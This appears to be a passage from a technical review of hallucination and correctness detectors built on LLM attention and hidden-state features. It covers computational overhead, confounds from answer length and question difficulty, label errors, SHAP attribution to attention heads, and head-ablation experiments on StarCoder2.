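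Some of the gains in F1 may come from a better threshold instead of a better ranking. With the smallest model on RAGTruth, adding the seven statistics to the hidden states raised F1 from 0.557 to 0.637, but AUROC only from 0.864 to 0.871. The clearest evidence that attention adds information the hidden states lack comes from the 8B model on HaluBench, where adding the sink values raised F1 from 0.742 to 0.791 and AUROC from 0.846 to 0.881. But the sink values came from every layer and the hidden states from only one, so hidden states from more layers might have helped just as much.

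Another option is to ask a language model whether the document supports the answer. The best of nine models the group tried, Qwen3.5-9B, had an AUROC of 0.909 on RAGTruth, higher than any of the classifiers. On HaluBench and TRIVIA+ it scored 0.859 and 0.786, while the 8B classifier with hidden states and sink values reached 0.881 and 0.824. The classifiers had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled answers, whereas the prompts contained at most eight examples.

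Output probabilities may also help a detector work on new material. The group fitted published detectors to one of HaluBench's six sources and tested them on the other five. RAUQ and INTRYGUE, which both combine attention with the output distribution, had the smallest drops in AUROC, at most 0.01. A simplified version of Lookback Lens dropped by 0.15 to 0.51. But INTRYGUE scored only about 0.4 on one source, DROP, and no method scored above 0.53 on the financial questions. Each source had fewer than 170 test examples.

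### The cost of extracting attention

FlashAttention discards the attention weights as it runs, so a detector must get its statistics from the running totals FlashAttention keeps or from extra computation.

The invented row for "sat" in the first section had scores of 3, 0, 2 and 1. The software can compute the trace for this row without holding all four weights at once. Suppose it handles two positions at a time and subtracts the highest score so far before taking exponentials, to keep the numbers small. The first block gives 1 and 0.05, and the second gives 0.37 and 0.14, for a total of 1.55. The squares of these four numbers add up to 1.16. Dividing 1.16 by 1.55² gives 0.48, the sum of the squared weights, so the trace is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52.

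Volodichev and colleagues sort the statistics by how much extra work they take:

- Running totals are enough for entropy, the largest weight, the share on the prompt, and the sum of squares that HeadEntropy's trace requires.
- A token's weight on itself, on the preceding token or on the first token takes one extra lookup per row.
- The total attention that a token receives from later tokens takes a second pass over all the scores.
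- TOHA's spanning forest needs the stored table.

For a single layer at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the running totals and lookups add 1% to 30% to the running time. With the second pass included, the overhead is 16% to 87%. Attention is only part of a model's computation, so the overhead for the whole of Qwen3-8B is lower. For the 0.6B model, the overhead falls from about 170% at 2,000 tokens to 6% at 35,000. Short inputs take a fixed 47 to 60 milliseconds longer, mostly because of Python code that the group thinks could be streamlined.

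The group's method saves proportionally more memory than time. On one example with 7,200 tokens, 785 of them in the answer, it added 53 milliseconds and 23 megabytes, while storing the answer's attention weights one layer at a time added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 gigabytes. The method currently works only on finished answers, so it can't yet check an answer token by token as the model writes it.

### What hidden states achieve alone

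In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) predicted whether an answer was correct from the hidden state at its first token, with about 75% accuracy. They used random forests as classifiers and tested six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

They also tried the logit lens, which converts each layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. Their features include the entropy of these probabilities and the rank of the chosen token. As a baseline, they asked each model to rate its confidence in its own answer from 0 to 100. These are averages over the six models:

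| Signal | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA AUROC | MMLU accuracy | MMLU AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common label | 0.630 | 0.500 | 0.621 | 0.500 |
| Stated confidence | 0.694 | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.567 |
| Hidden state at the first token, best layer | 0.743 | 0.675 | 0.738 | 0.700 |
| Logit lens, all layers | 0.765 | 0.810 | 0.726 | 0.805 |

Predictions from the hidden states are only 11 or 12 percentage points more accurate than guessing the more common label. They also aren't a strong baseline for attention methods, since Ostmeier and colleagues got a much higher average AUROC from hidden states on other models and datasets.

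The entropy and cross-entropy of the final layer were the most important logit-lens features. Even so, classifiers that used only the earlier layers did better than those that used only the final layer, so the earlier layers contain information about correctness that the output probabilities don't. Liu and colleagues didn't use attention statistics to predict correctness, so their results don't show whether attention would have added further information.

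Studies of code also tend to find that hidden states predict correctness better than output probabilities do. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) reports that a direction in the hidden states identified correct programs better than the model's confidence did. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) asked Qwen3-Coder-30B whether programs were correct and then predicted whether its verdicts were right. They copied parts of the hidden state from one input to another to find the part that controls the verdict. A classifier using that part beat output confidence by 0.11 in AUROC, and by 0.09 when the programming language changed. The advantage didn't carry over consistently to gpt-oss-20b or to a different benchmark.

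*LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, a small experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, fits a linear formula that uses the hidden state at a token to estimate the logit the model gave that token one step earlier. The "accuracy" in the title refers to this logit. In "The cat sat", for example, the formula uses the hidden state at "sat" to estimate how strongly the model had expected "sat" after "The cat". In the second half of the layers, except the last, the estimates explained over 60% of the variation in the logits.

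By that point the model has already read the correct token, so the experiment doesn't predict an error before the answer is known. Common words also tend to get higher logits, so a formula that used only the token's identity might do fairly well. The result is more relevant to detectors that read a finished answer. If the hidden states already reflect how surprising each token was, that could explain why adding logits to hidden states raised AUROC by less than 0.01 in every pair Volodichev and colleagues tested.

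### How length affects the scores

If a head spreads its attention equally over n tokens, each weight is 1/n. The squared weights add up to n × 1/n², or 1/n, so the trace is 1 − 1/n. It therefore rises with the number of tokens, from 0.90 for 10 to 0.98 for 50, even if the answer is no less correct.

Most heads don't spread their attention evenly. Suppose a head always puts 60% of its weight on the start marker and divides the rest evenly among the other tokens. The following table shows four measures of the spread of its attention, where N is the number of positions, including the marker.

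| Measure | 20 other tokens | 1,000 other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0.632 | 0.640 |
| Shannon entropy, H₁ | 1.87 | 3.44 |
| H₁ / log N | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| log N − H₁ | 1.17 | 3.47 |

The trace changes least, by 0.008, but that is still more than twice the drop of 0.0035 that Ostmeier and colleagues linked to learning a fact. Raw entropy, which More and Pawar use, nearly doubles. Li and colleagues divide by log N to remove the effect of length, but for this head the result falls as the text gets longer. The head seems to have become much narrower on van Dijk's measure, shown in the last row. These adjustments are exact only when attention is spread equally.

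The length of an answer often predicts whether it is wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* found that hallucinated answers tended to be longer and that simple length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, for one model, the hallucination rate rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of responses to 0.85 in the longest fifth. On the 10,000 HaluEval answers in HaluBench, Volodichev and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.970 from word count alone, because most correct answers are short names and most hallucinated ones are long sentences.

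Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much is Left?* that a linear classifier could estimate a response's total length from the hidden states of the prompt, so a correctness predictor that uses hidden states could also be relying on length.

### Controlling for length

One solution is to match the answers by length. Volodichev and colleagues kept equal numbers of supported and hallucinated HaluEval answers at every word count, which reduced the AUROC of length alone to exactly 0.5. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matches answers within ranges of length, and length alone then has an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530.

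Researchers can also report results separately for short and long answers. The internal-state detector in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) had an AUROC of at least 0.955 in every quarter of the length range. For the longest tenth, the estimate was 0.865, based on only 31 examples.

A third method, residualization, subtracts the part of each feature that length can predict. Di Cicco (2026) used it in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, which covered 444 programming tasks. He predicted whether Qwen3-4B's first program would pass the tests from the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. For each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, he fitted a straight line against prompt length on the training tasks and subtracted the line's prediction. If the line rises by 0.01 per token, for example, the amount subtracted is 1 larger for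 a prompt that is 100 tokens longer.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state with the effect of prompt length subtracted | 0.842 |
| Prompt length only | 0.657 |

Prompt length therefore explains only a small part of this result. But a linear correction can't fully remove a nonlinear effect, and attention entropy grows roughly with the logarithm of length, so an attention study should also subtract the effect of log length. Di Cicco controlled for prompt length but not response length. He limited each program to 1,024 tokens, so if the hidden states encode how long the response will be, the classifier may partly be predicting which programs will exceed the limit.

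Among the attention studies, Katzy and colleagues control for length by giving every input 256 tokens. More and Pawar report no length control, although their classifier uses the highest entropy in the answer, which tends to rise as the answer gets longer. The main comparisons in HeadEntropy, HalluZig and PAS don't include a classifier that uses only length.

Answer length could also explain some of the gains that Volodichev and colleagues found. The seven statistics brought significant gains only on RAGTruth questions, where longer answers are more often hallucinated and word count alone has an AUROC of 0.702, and not on the filtered HaluBench data. The logit features probably reflect length too, because they include extreme values over the answer. Adding word count to each set of features would show how much of the gain remains. The evidence for the sink values is stronger, because their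 significant gains were on the filtered HaluBench data.

### Hard questions and mixed tasks

As the question-only classifiers suggest, a detector can get a high AUROC just by recognizing hard questions. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard one ten times each, and gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A detector scores every answer to the easy question 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1. Of the 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it ranks 81 correctly and 1 incorrectly, and 18 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.90, even though the detector does no better than guessing among answers to the same question.

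Campos and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Their predictors of program correctness transferred between benchmarks largely because they identified problems the model tends to fail, and they had limited ability to rank different programs for the same problem. Campos and colleagues recommend reporting this ranking ability alongside the overall AUROC. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, however, choosing among candidate programs by their hidden states increased the share of problems solved. *No answer needed* identifies a direction in hidden states that predicts correctness before the model produces an answer, so this predictor has the same limitation as the question-only version of HeadEntropy.

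Question difficulty also affects comparisons between signals. Output probabilities, hidden states and attention may all indicate that a question is hard, and combining them may only improve the estimate of difficulty. The strongest evidence that attention reflects more than difficulty comes from tests that hold the input fixed, such as the choice between continuations in *Lookback Lens* and the paired answers in Role-Break.

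Mixing tasks creates a similar problem. *Grounding Probes* (2026) evaluates a hidden-state classifier on RAGTruth, where hallucination rates differ between tasks, such as question answering and summarization, and between the models that wrote the answers. The classifier's AUROC averaged 0.859 within tasks but was 0.894 when all the answers were pooled. If summaries contain more errors than other answers, a classifier can raise its pooled AUROC by recognizing summaries, even if it can't tell which summaries contain errors.

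Attention patterns can easily reveal the format of a task, because a head that follows a list or a table behaves differently from one that follows a paragraph. Similar cues could affect the random-masking test on Java code. Katzy and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect predictions overall, but their paper doesn't describe balancing them for each kind of token. If the model usually predicts closing brackets correctly, a classifier could gain some accuracy just by detecting that the missing token is a closing bracket.

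### Errors in the labels

Random mistakes in the labels make every detector look worse. If half the answers are correct and a share e of the labels is flipped at random, the measured AUROC is

measured AUROC = e + (1 − 2e) × true AUROC

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score 0.82. The label errors shrink the AUROC gap between two signals by a fifth, which makes a small contribution from attention harder to detect.

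Systematic labelling mistakes can favour one signal over another. If the labelling rule marks long but correct answers as wrong, any feature that grows with length will seem to predict errors. More and Pawar's automatic parser had trouble with some of the complex notation in MATH-500, and they acknowledge that this could bias the results if the failures are related to whether the reasoning is correct.

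*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that existing detectors were better at recognizing answers in which the model expresses uncertainty than at recognizing actual hallucinations. A study that counts "I'm not sure" as an error can therefore give a high score to a detector that mostly finds such phrases. Output signals were best at finding uncertain answers and worst at finding confabulations, which contain no verbal sign of doubt. Signals from the model's internal states did better on confabulations, so studies that report the two kinds of answer separately would show more fairly what attention adds.

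## How SHAP assigns a correctness prediction to attention heads

SHAP divides a classifier's single prediction among its features. When each feature describes one attention head, SHAP gives each head a number for how far it moved the prediction towards "correct" or "incorrect". Katzy et al. and Ostmeier et al. both use SHAP to look for the heads that matter most to their classifiers, and find that some heads get much more credit than others. But many heads carry overlapping information, so SHAP could credit different heads in another, equally accurate classifier.

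### Sharing credit between two heads

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. What a member adds can depend on who has already joined, so the formula averages that contribution over every order in which the members could join. In SHAP the members are features:

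φᵢ = (1 / M!) Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over all M! orderings. S is the set of features that come before i in an ordering, and v(S) is the classifier's average output when only the features in S have known values.

An invented decision tree shows how this works. Its output is in log-odds, the logarithm of P / (1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that the answer is correct. The log-odds are 0 when "correct" and "incorrect" are equally likely and positive when "correct" is more likely. The tree first checks whether head 12's pattern is striped. If it isn't, the output is 1. If it is, the tree also checks head 30, and the output is −2 if that head is idle and 0 if it is active. The four combinations of head 12 (striped or not) and head 30 (idle or active) are equally common, so the average output is 0.

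Suppose head 12 is striped and head 30 is idle. If head 12 is added first, the expected output falls from 0 to −1, the average of −2 and 0. Adding head 30 then lowers it to −2. In the other order, head 30 lowers the expected output from 0 to −0.5, the average of −2 and 1, and head 12 then lowers it to −2. Head 12 contributes −1 in one order and −1.5 in the other, so its SHAP value is the average, −1.25. Head 30 contributes −1 and −0.5, so its SHAP value is −0.75.

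| Head 12 | Head 30 | Output | SHAP value, head 12 | SHAP value, head 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped | idle | −2 | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| striped | active | 0 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| not striped | idle | 1 | +1.25 | −0.25 |
| not striped | active | 1 | +0.75 | +0.25 |

The two values in each row add up to the output because the average output here is 0. Otherwise, they would add up to the output minus the average.

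*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists three rules that only this way of dividing the total satisfies. Features that always make the same contribution as each other get the same credit, and a feature that never makes a difference gets none. If a model is the sum of two others, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits in those two. This last rule is convenient for boosted trees because their output is a sum over many trees.

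### What leaving out a head means

A fitted classifier needs a value for every head, so a head can't simply be deleted from its input. Lundberg and Lee describe an older method that trains a new classifier for each subset of features. The smallest StarCoder2 model has 720 heads, so this method would need more than 10^216 classifiers. SHAP instead keeps the one classifier and averages its output over values that the missing features could have had. This step does not rerun the language model or change its output, because leaving out a head only hides one number from the classifier.

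Averaging still leaves far too many subsets to go through one by one. Tree SHAP, a version for decision trees, avoids this by using the trees' structure. As Kumar and colleagues explain, it relies on the share of training examples that reach each end point of a tree. The algorithm follows the matching branch when a test uses a known head, and follows both branches when the head is missing, weighting each by its share of the training examples. Each path through a tree tests only a few heads, so the algorithm can cover all the relevant subsets in one pass. It then adds up the results for all the trees.

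Logistic regression is even simpler, because its log-odds are a constant b plus a sum of coefficients times features. If the features are independent, a missing feature can be replaced by its average μ:

v(S) = b + Σ βⱼxⱼ (features in S) + Σ βⱼμⱼ (all others)

When feature i joins, βᵢμᵢ becomes βᵢxᵢ and nothing else changes. The contribution is the same in every ordering, so there is nothing to average:

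φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

A head's SHAP value is its coefficient times its feature's deviation from the average. In the invented example below, a classifier uses three heads and has a constant b of 4.4. Each head's feature is its trace, HeadEntropy's measure of how widely the head spreads its attention.

| Head | Coefficient | Average trace | Trace in this answer | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −1.2 |
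| B | −4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.4 |
| C | +5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.5 |

With all three heads at their averages, the log-odds are 4.4 − 3.0 − 2.4 + 1.5, or 0.5. Adding the SHAP values gives 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.2, a 55% chance that the answer is correct. Putting the actual traces into the formula gives the same result: 4.4 − 4.2 − 2.0 + 2.0 = 0.2. (Lundberg and Lee print the starting value as b alone, but the sum only works in general if it also includes the coefficients times the averages.)

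Head B has a negative coefficient but a positive SHAP value, because its attention was narrower than usual. So whether a head counts for or against an answer depends on both the coefficient and the answer. A head's effect on the probability also depends on the other heads. Head A's SHAP value of −1.2 lowers the probability from 62% to 33% when added to log-odds of 0.5. If the log-odds had started at 4, the probability would have fallen only from 98% to 94%.

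### Maps of the heads in StarCoder2

Each SHAP value applies to one prediction, so researchers have to combine many of them to describe a head in general. A plain average doesn't work well. In the tree example, both heads affect the output, but each head's values average 0 over the four cases.

Katzy and colleagues avoid this by averaging separately within each cluster, or type of pattern a head produced. They then take the largest difference between any two cluster averages for each head. In the tree example, head 12 averages −1 when its pattern is striped and +1 when it isn't, so its difference is 2. Head 30 averages −0.5 when idle and +0.5 when active, so its difference is 1.

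They plotted this difference for every head. For line endings, a few heads stand out, while the difference is close to zero for most, and the maps are sparser in the larger models. In the 15B model, different heads stand out in different tasks. They take the increase in sparsity as a hint that heads become more specialized as models grow, and suggest looking for the causes of errors in the heads that stand out.

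A simpler explanation for the increased sparsity may be that every classifier learned from the same number of examples, about 10,000, whatever the size of the language model. If that is only enough data for a classifier to use 100 heads, those heads would be 14% of the 3B model's 720 but 5% of the 15B model's 1,920. The 15B model's map would then look sparser even if its heads were no more specialized. Fitting classifiers to random sets of 720 heads from the 15B model would test this.

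The measure also tends to give higher scores to heads with many clusters, because the largest gap among ten averages is usually wider than the gap between two, especially when some clusters contain few predictions and their averages are noisy. A head with only one cluster has no gap, so it can't score highly. The weaker classifiers were barely better than guessing, so a larger part of their SHAP values probably reflects chance patterns in the training examples. This noise could cause some of the differences between the tasks' maps.

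An appendix to the paper maps each head's average SHAP value without separating the clusters, and the researchers used these averages to choose which heads to switch off. A real classifier's averages needn't be exactly 0 as they are in the tree example, but a head with strong effects in both directions can still average near 0 and look neutral.

### Depth and entropy in HeadEntropy

Ostmeier and colleagues computed SHAP values for HeadEntropy's logistic regression and report that the largest are in the middle layers. They averaged the positions of the layers with above-average SHAP values, on a scale from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end.

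| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.327 | 0.532 | 0.519 | 0.513 |
| HotpotQA | 0.469 | 0.491 | 0.464 | not tested |
| MedMCQA | 0.354 | 0.552 | 0.565 | 0.489 |

These numbers are weak evidence that the middle layers matter most. The average position would also be about 0.5 if the important layers were scattered at random through the network, or if half were near the start and half near the end. All the Qwen3 results are within 0.07 of 0.5. Only Llama's results on TriviaQA and MedMCQA are clearly different, with an average position about a third of the way through the network. Reporting the share of the total SHAP value in each third of the network would show whether the middle layers matter most.

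The group also trained classifiers on the final layer alone and then added earlier layers, five at a time. AUROC rose with the first few additions and levelled off well before all the layers were included. The final layer alone is therefore not enough, but the test doesn't show that the middle layers are the best ones. If many layers carry the same information, whichever are added late will seem to contribute little. The Shapley value avoids this problem by averaging over orderings. Repeating the test from the first layer forwards would be an easy way to check whether the order affects the result.

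The middle layers get some support from van Dijk's classifier, which suffered most, though only slightly, when he removed the middle third.

Ostmeier and colleagues report that the heads with the highest attention entropy carry the most predictive signal. They plotted the entropy of every head in OLMo-2-1B during training and coloured each line by the head's SHAP value in the final classifier. The plot covers one small model on one dataset, and they give no correlation.

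The high SHAP values of high-entropy heads may also partly reflect the scale of the features. A head that nearly always puts its weight on the start marker has low entropy that hardly changes between answers. Its entropy therefore stays close to its average, which makes its SHAP value small unless its coefficient is very large. Because HeadEntropy's L1 penalty discourages large coefficients, it favours heads whose entropy varies widely, unless the features are first rescaled to vary by the same amount. Researchers could test whether high-entropy heads are more informative by measuring the AUROC of each head by itself.

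### Two heads with the same information

The SHAP formula for logistic regression assumes independent features, but attention heads are often correlated because text length affects many heads at once and several heads can have similar functions.

Suppose two heads always have the same trace, and a 0.1 increase in that trace should lower the log-odds by 0.6. Any two coefficients that add up to −6 will do this. The resulting classifiers make the same prediction for every real answer, but their SHAP values can be very different. The table shows the values for an answer in which both traces are 0.1 above average. Its last two columns come from two ways of filling in a missing head.

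| Coefficients | Marginal SHAP values | Conditional SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| −6 and 0 | −0.6 and 0 | −0.3 and −0.3 |
| −3 and −3 | −0.3 and −0.3 | −0.3 and −0.3 |
| −10 and +4 | −1.0 and +0.4 | −0.3 and −0.3 |

Marginal (or interventional) SHAP fills in the missing head with values from the full dataset, regardless of the known head's value. This gives each head its coefficient times its deviation, as before. Conditional (or observational) SHAP uses only values consistent with the known head's value. Since the two traces are always the same, knowing one head's value determines the other's. The head added first therefore gets the full −0.6 and the head added second gets 0, so each averages −0.3 over the two orders.

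The L1 penalty makes the choice of head partly arbitrary. It adds up the absolute sizes of the coefficients, which gives 6 for the first two rows of the table and 14 for the last. This rules out the last row, but the penalty is the same whether one head gets the whole coefficient or the two heads share it equally. When two heads are nearly identical, a small accidental advantage in the training examples can give one of them the whole coefficient, and another sample of answers could give it to the other. A penalty on squared coefficients would produce the equal split, because 9 + 9 is less than 36.

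Boosted trees can have a similar problem. Once a tree has used one of two similar heads, adding the other improves the prediction very little, so later trees are less likely to use it.

Duplicating a head can also change the credit given to other heads. Kumar and colleagues show this for conditional SHAP by adding a redundant copy of a feature. In the tree example, if the classifier also receives a copy of head 30 and the case is again striped and idle, the original and the copy get −0.33 each, or −0.67 together, compared with −0.75 for head 30 alone. Head 12's value changes from −1.25 to −1.33, although the output and head 12's pattern have not changed. The total credit for a group of similar heads can therefore depend on how many heads it contains.

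### Which version to use

Researchers have long disagreed about whether marginal or conditional SHAP is better. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal SHAP. In their example, a function takes two inputs, which are either both 0 or both 1, and outputs the first. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Conditional SHAP gives each input 0.25, although the function doesn't use the second. Marginal SHAP gives the second input 0. Janzing and colleagues see the inputs as causes of the output, so for them, explaining the output means asking what would happen if someone changed one input and left the others alone.

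Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and marginal SHAP a catch-22. Conditional SHAP can give credit to features the classifier doesn't use, and it requires a model of how every subset of features is related to the rest. Marginal SHAP evaluates the classifier on combinations that never occur. For the two identical heads, these include cases where one trace is 0.1 above average and the other isn't. The classifier with coefficients −10 and +4 gives odd outputs for such cases, which produce its SHAP values of −1.0 and +0.4. With boosted trees, the output for an impossible combination can be almost arbitrary, because no training example constrained it. Impossible combinations can also arise with Role-Break's features, because the four shares of a head's attention must add up to 1 and mixing shares from different words can break that rule.

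In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply to Kumar and colleagues that each version suits a different purpose, and support this with two experiments.

One experiment used a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by SHAP value and, in that order, replaced up to ten of them with their averages. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs an explanation of the bank's actual model, because changing a feature that the model doesn't use won't by itself lower the predicted risk.

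In the other experiment, the researchers used SHAP to look for a fact about the world, namely which genes affected a drug response. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a linear model with an L1 penalty. They then tried to recover the 40 genes from the model's SHAP values. This time, the conditional ranking found more of the right genes. The L1 penalty had picked a few genes from each correlated group, and conditional SHAP spread the credit to the others. Adding a penalty on squared coefficients also helped, because the model itself then spread weight across correlated genes.

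The search for important heads resembles the gene experiment more than the loan experiment. Katzy and colleagues want to know which parts of StarCoder2 deserve a closer look, and a head that an L1-penalized classifier drops in favor of a similar one deserves it as much as the head it keeps. Marginal SHAP would give the dropped head a score of zero. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, a paper on detecting when a model's data has changed, recommends marginal SHAP for models that rely on few features and conditional SHAP when the inputs are highly correlated.

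 HeadEntropy's classifier fits both descriptions, so this 2025 paper doesn't settle which version it should use.

Neither Katzy and colleagues nor Ostmeier and colleagues specify which version of SHAP they use. For boosted trees, the two versions can be hard to tell apart even from the method itself. Kumar and colleagues class Tree SHAP as conditional, but it can miss a connection between features. Suppose that in the tree example head 30 is idle only when head 12 is striped. If head 30 is idle, the output must then be −2. But Tree SHAP still gives each branch of the test on head 12 half the weight and produces −0.5, the same as marginal SHAP. Janzing and colleagues note that the developers of the SHAP software later changed its tree method to use marginal averages.

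Researchers still disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts Janzing and colleagues' position with that of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer conditional values for risk management because marginal ones can give implausibly large credit to highly correlated features. Another option is to use knowledge of what causes what. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) mentions a method that credits the links between features instead of the features. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to average only over orderings in which causes come before their effects. This would suit a transformer, where heads in early layers can influence heads in later layers but not the reverse. Kumar and colleagues object that the results would depend heavily on how much the researcher already knows about the causes.

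### Credit for a head that made no difference

Huang and Marques-Silva make a more basic objection, which applies even when the features are independent. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. They show that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value and a relevant one can have a Shapley value of 0, sometimes for the same prediction.

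The tree example contains a case of the first kind. When head 12 isn't striped, the output is 1 regardless of head 30, so head 30 is irrelevant to that prediction. Its SHAP value is still −0.25 if it is idle. This value comes from the ordering in which head 30 is added first, when head 12's pattern is still unknown and an idle head 30 lowers the expected output.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes/no inputs. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens because the calculation uses all subsets of features, including some that should not count.

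How serious this is depends on what the SHAP value is used for. The −0.25 reasonably describes how an idle head 30 changes the expected output when other heads may be unknown, but it is a poor guide to which heads determined this particular output. The proofs show that such cases exist, but the *Refutation* paper leaves to future research how often they occur in classifiers with hundreds of heads. The objection is weaker for HeadEntropy's logistic regression, because a head with a coefficient of 0 always gets a marginal SHAP value of 0 and every other head affects the log-odds of every answer. It applies more to the boosted trees that Katzy and colleagues use.

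### What the highlighted heads have in common

Correlated heads may also explain a puzzle that Ostmeier and colleagues left open: in some of HeadEntropy's heads, wide attention counts in favour of an answer. Suppose the trace of head A rises by 0.10 when the answer is wrong and by 0.05 when the answer is long. The trace of head B rises by 0.05 when the answer is long and doesn't depend on correctness at all. With coefficients of −10 for A and +10 for B, the effect of length cancels out:

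| Answer | Effect of A | Effect of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, long | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, short | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong, long | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |

Head B gets a positive coefficient only because the classifier uses it to correct head A, not because wide attention in head B is a sign that the output is correct. Head B would have no predictive value by itself, so fitting a separate classifier to each head would show how many of the positive coefficients arise this way.

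The sparse maps need a similar check, because a classifier can work with only a few heads even when many carry the information. In van Dijk's tests, the other heads could replace the 50 with the largest coefficients. A map's sparsity also depends on the classifier's L1 penalty, since a stronger penalty sets more coefficients to zero.

Refitting the classifier on different samples, as Waldendorf and colleagues did for speech models, would show which heads SHAP highlights consistently. Katzy and colleagues already trained ten classifiers per task for cross-validation, so comparing the ten maps would take little extra work. If the same heads stood out each time, the result would probably not be an accident of sampling, though the classifiers could all be using the same one of several similar heads.

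Even a perfectly stable map of SHAP values would describe the classifier, not the language model. A head can get a large SHAP value without causing any errors, because its attention may change with the length of the text or the difficulty of the code, or respond to a mistake that began in an earlier layer. To find out whether a head affects the answer, researchers have to change the language model's computation, for example by switching the head off, or compute Shapley values from the language model's output while heads are removed.

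## What happens when the highlighted heads are switched off

Katzy and colleagues switched off the heads that SHAP highlighted in StarCoder2. Switching off a few of them improved next-token accuracy on the test samples, but switching off a few hundred destroyed it. These heads clearly affect the model's output, but the evidence that they cause its errors is much weaker.

### Why a head can predict errors without causing them

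Suppose a head spreads its attention widely whenever a Java file uses unfamiliar names, and StarCoder2 also makes more mistakes in such files. A classifier can use this head to predict errors. But if the head's output has little effect on the next token, switching the head off won't prevent the errors.

Conversely, a head might push the model towards the wrong token in every file while its attention pattern stays the same. The classifier would get the same feature value for right and wrong predictions, so the head's SHAP value would be zero, although removing the head would improve the model.

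Head ablation can tell such cases apart. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the basic procedure, which is to set the head's output vector to zero, run the model on the same examples and compare:

effect of head h = accuracy of the full model − accuracy without h

A positive number means that the head helps. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that looking at attention patterns helps generate hypotheses, but that only a causal test can establish which patterns drive the model's behaviour. SHAP is not a causal test because it never changes the language model.

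Ablating one head at a time can miss heads that do the same job. If either of two heads can do the job alone, removing just one changes nothing, so both look useless.

### The experiment on StarCoder2

For each task, Katzy and colleagues ranked the heads by average SHAP value and selected three groups: the heads with the highest averages, which the classifier associates with correct predictions; those with the lowest, which it associates with errors; and those with averages near zero. They switched off increasing numbers of heads from each group, from 1 up to 800 where the group had that many. As a further control, they switched off the same numbers of heads chosen at random.

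Each reduced model repeated 2,000 predictions, 1,000 that the full model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. The researchers counted the wrong predictions that became right and subtracted the number of right ones that became wrong.

The largest net gain was 271 predictions, for line endings with the 15B model. On string literals, the hardest task for the classifier, the largest net gain was 112, with the 3B model. Both gains came from removing a small number of heads with very high or very low SHAP values. When the researchers removed many more, all 1,000 correct predictions became wrong and none of the wrong ones became right. The table shows roughly how many heads they had removed by then.

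| Task and model | Highest SHAP values | Lowest SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| String literals, 3B | 200 | 100 |
| String literals, 7B | 200 | 200 |
| Line endings, 3B | 400 | 200 |
| Line endings, 7B | 400 | 400 |

For the 3B model, these numbers range from 14% to 56% of all its heads. Removing random heads or heads with SHAP values near zero caused only a gradual decline. This shows that the model depends more on the highlighted heads than on typical ones, which is the experiment's clearest causal result.

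The near-zero group is a weaker control than it seems because it can include heads that are idle on every input. Such a head always produces the same kind of pattern, so its SHAP value is close to zero, and removing it should do little harm. The random group probably contains some idle heads too. A stricter control would match each highlighted head with another head whose output vector is about as large.

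The collapse may also have little to do with the task itself. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* calls a head task-specific only if removing it badly hurts one task and barely affects unrelated ones. Katzy and colleagues report the effect of switching off each set of heads only on the task they chose it for, so a model that can no longer end a line may be unable to predict anything else either.

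### What a gain of 13.6% means

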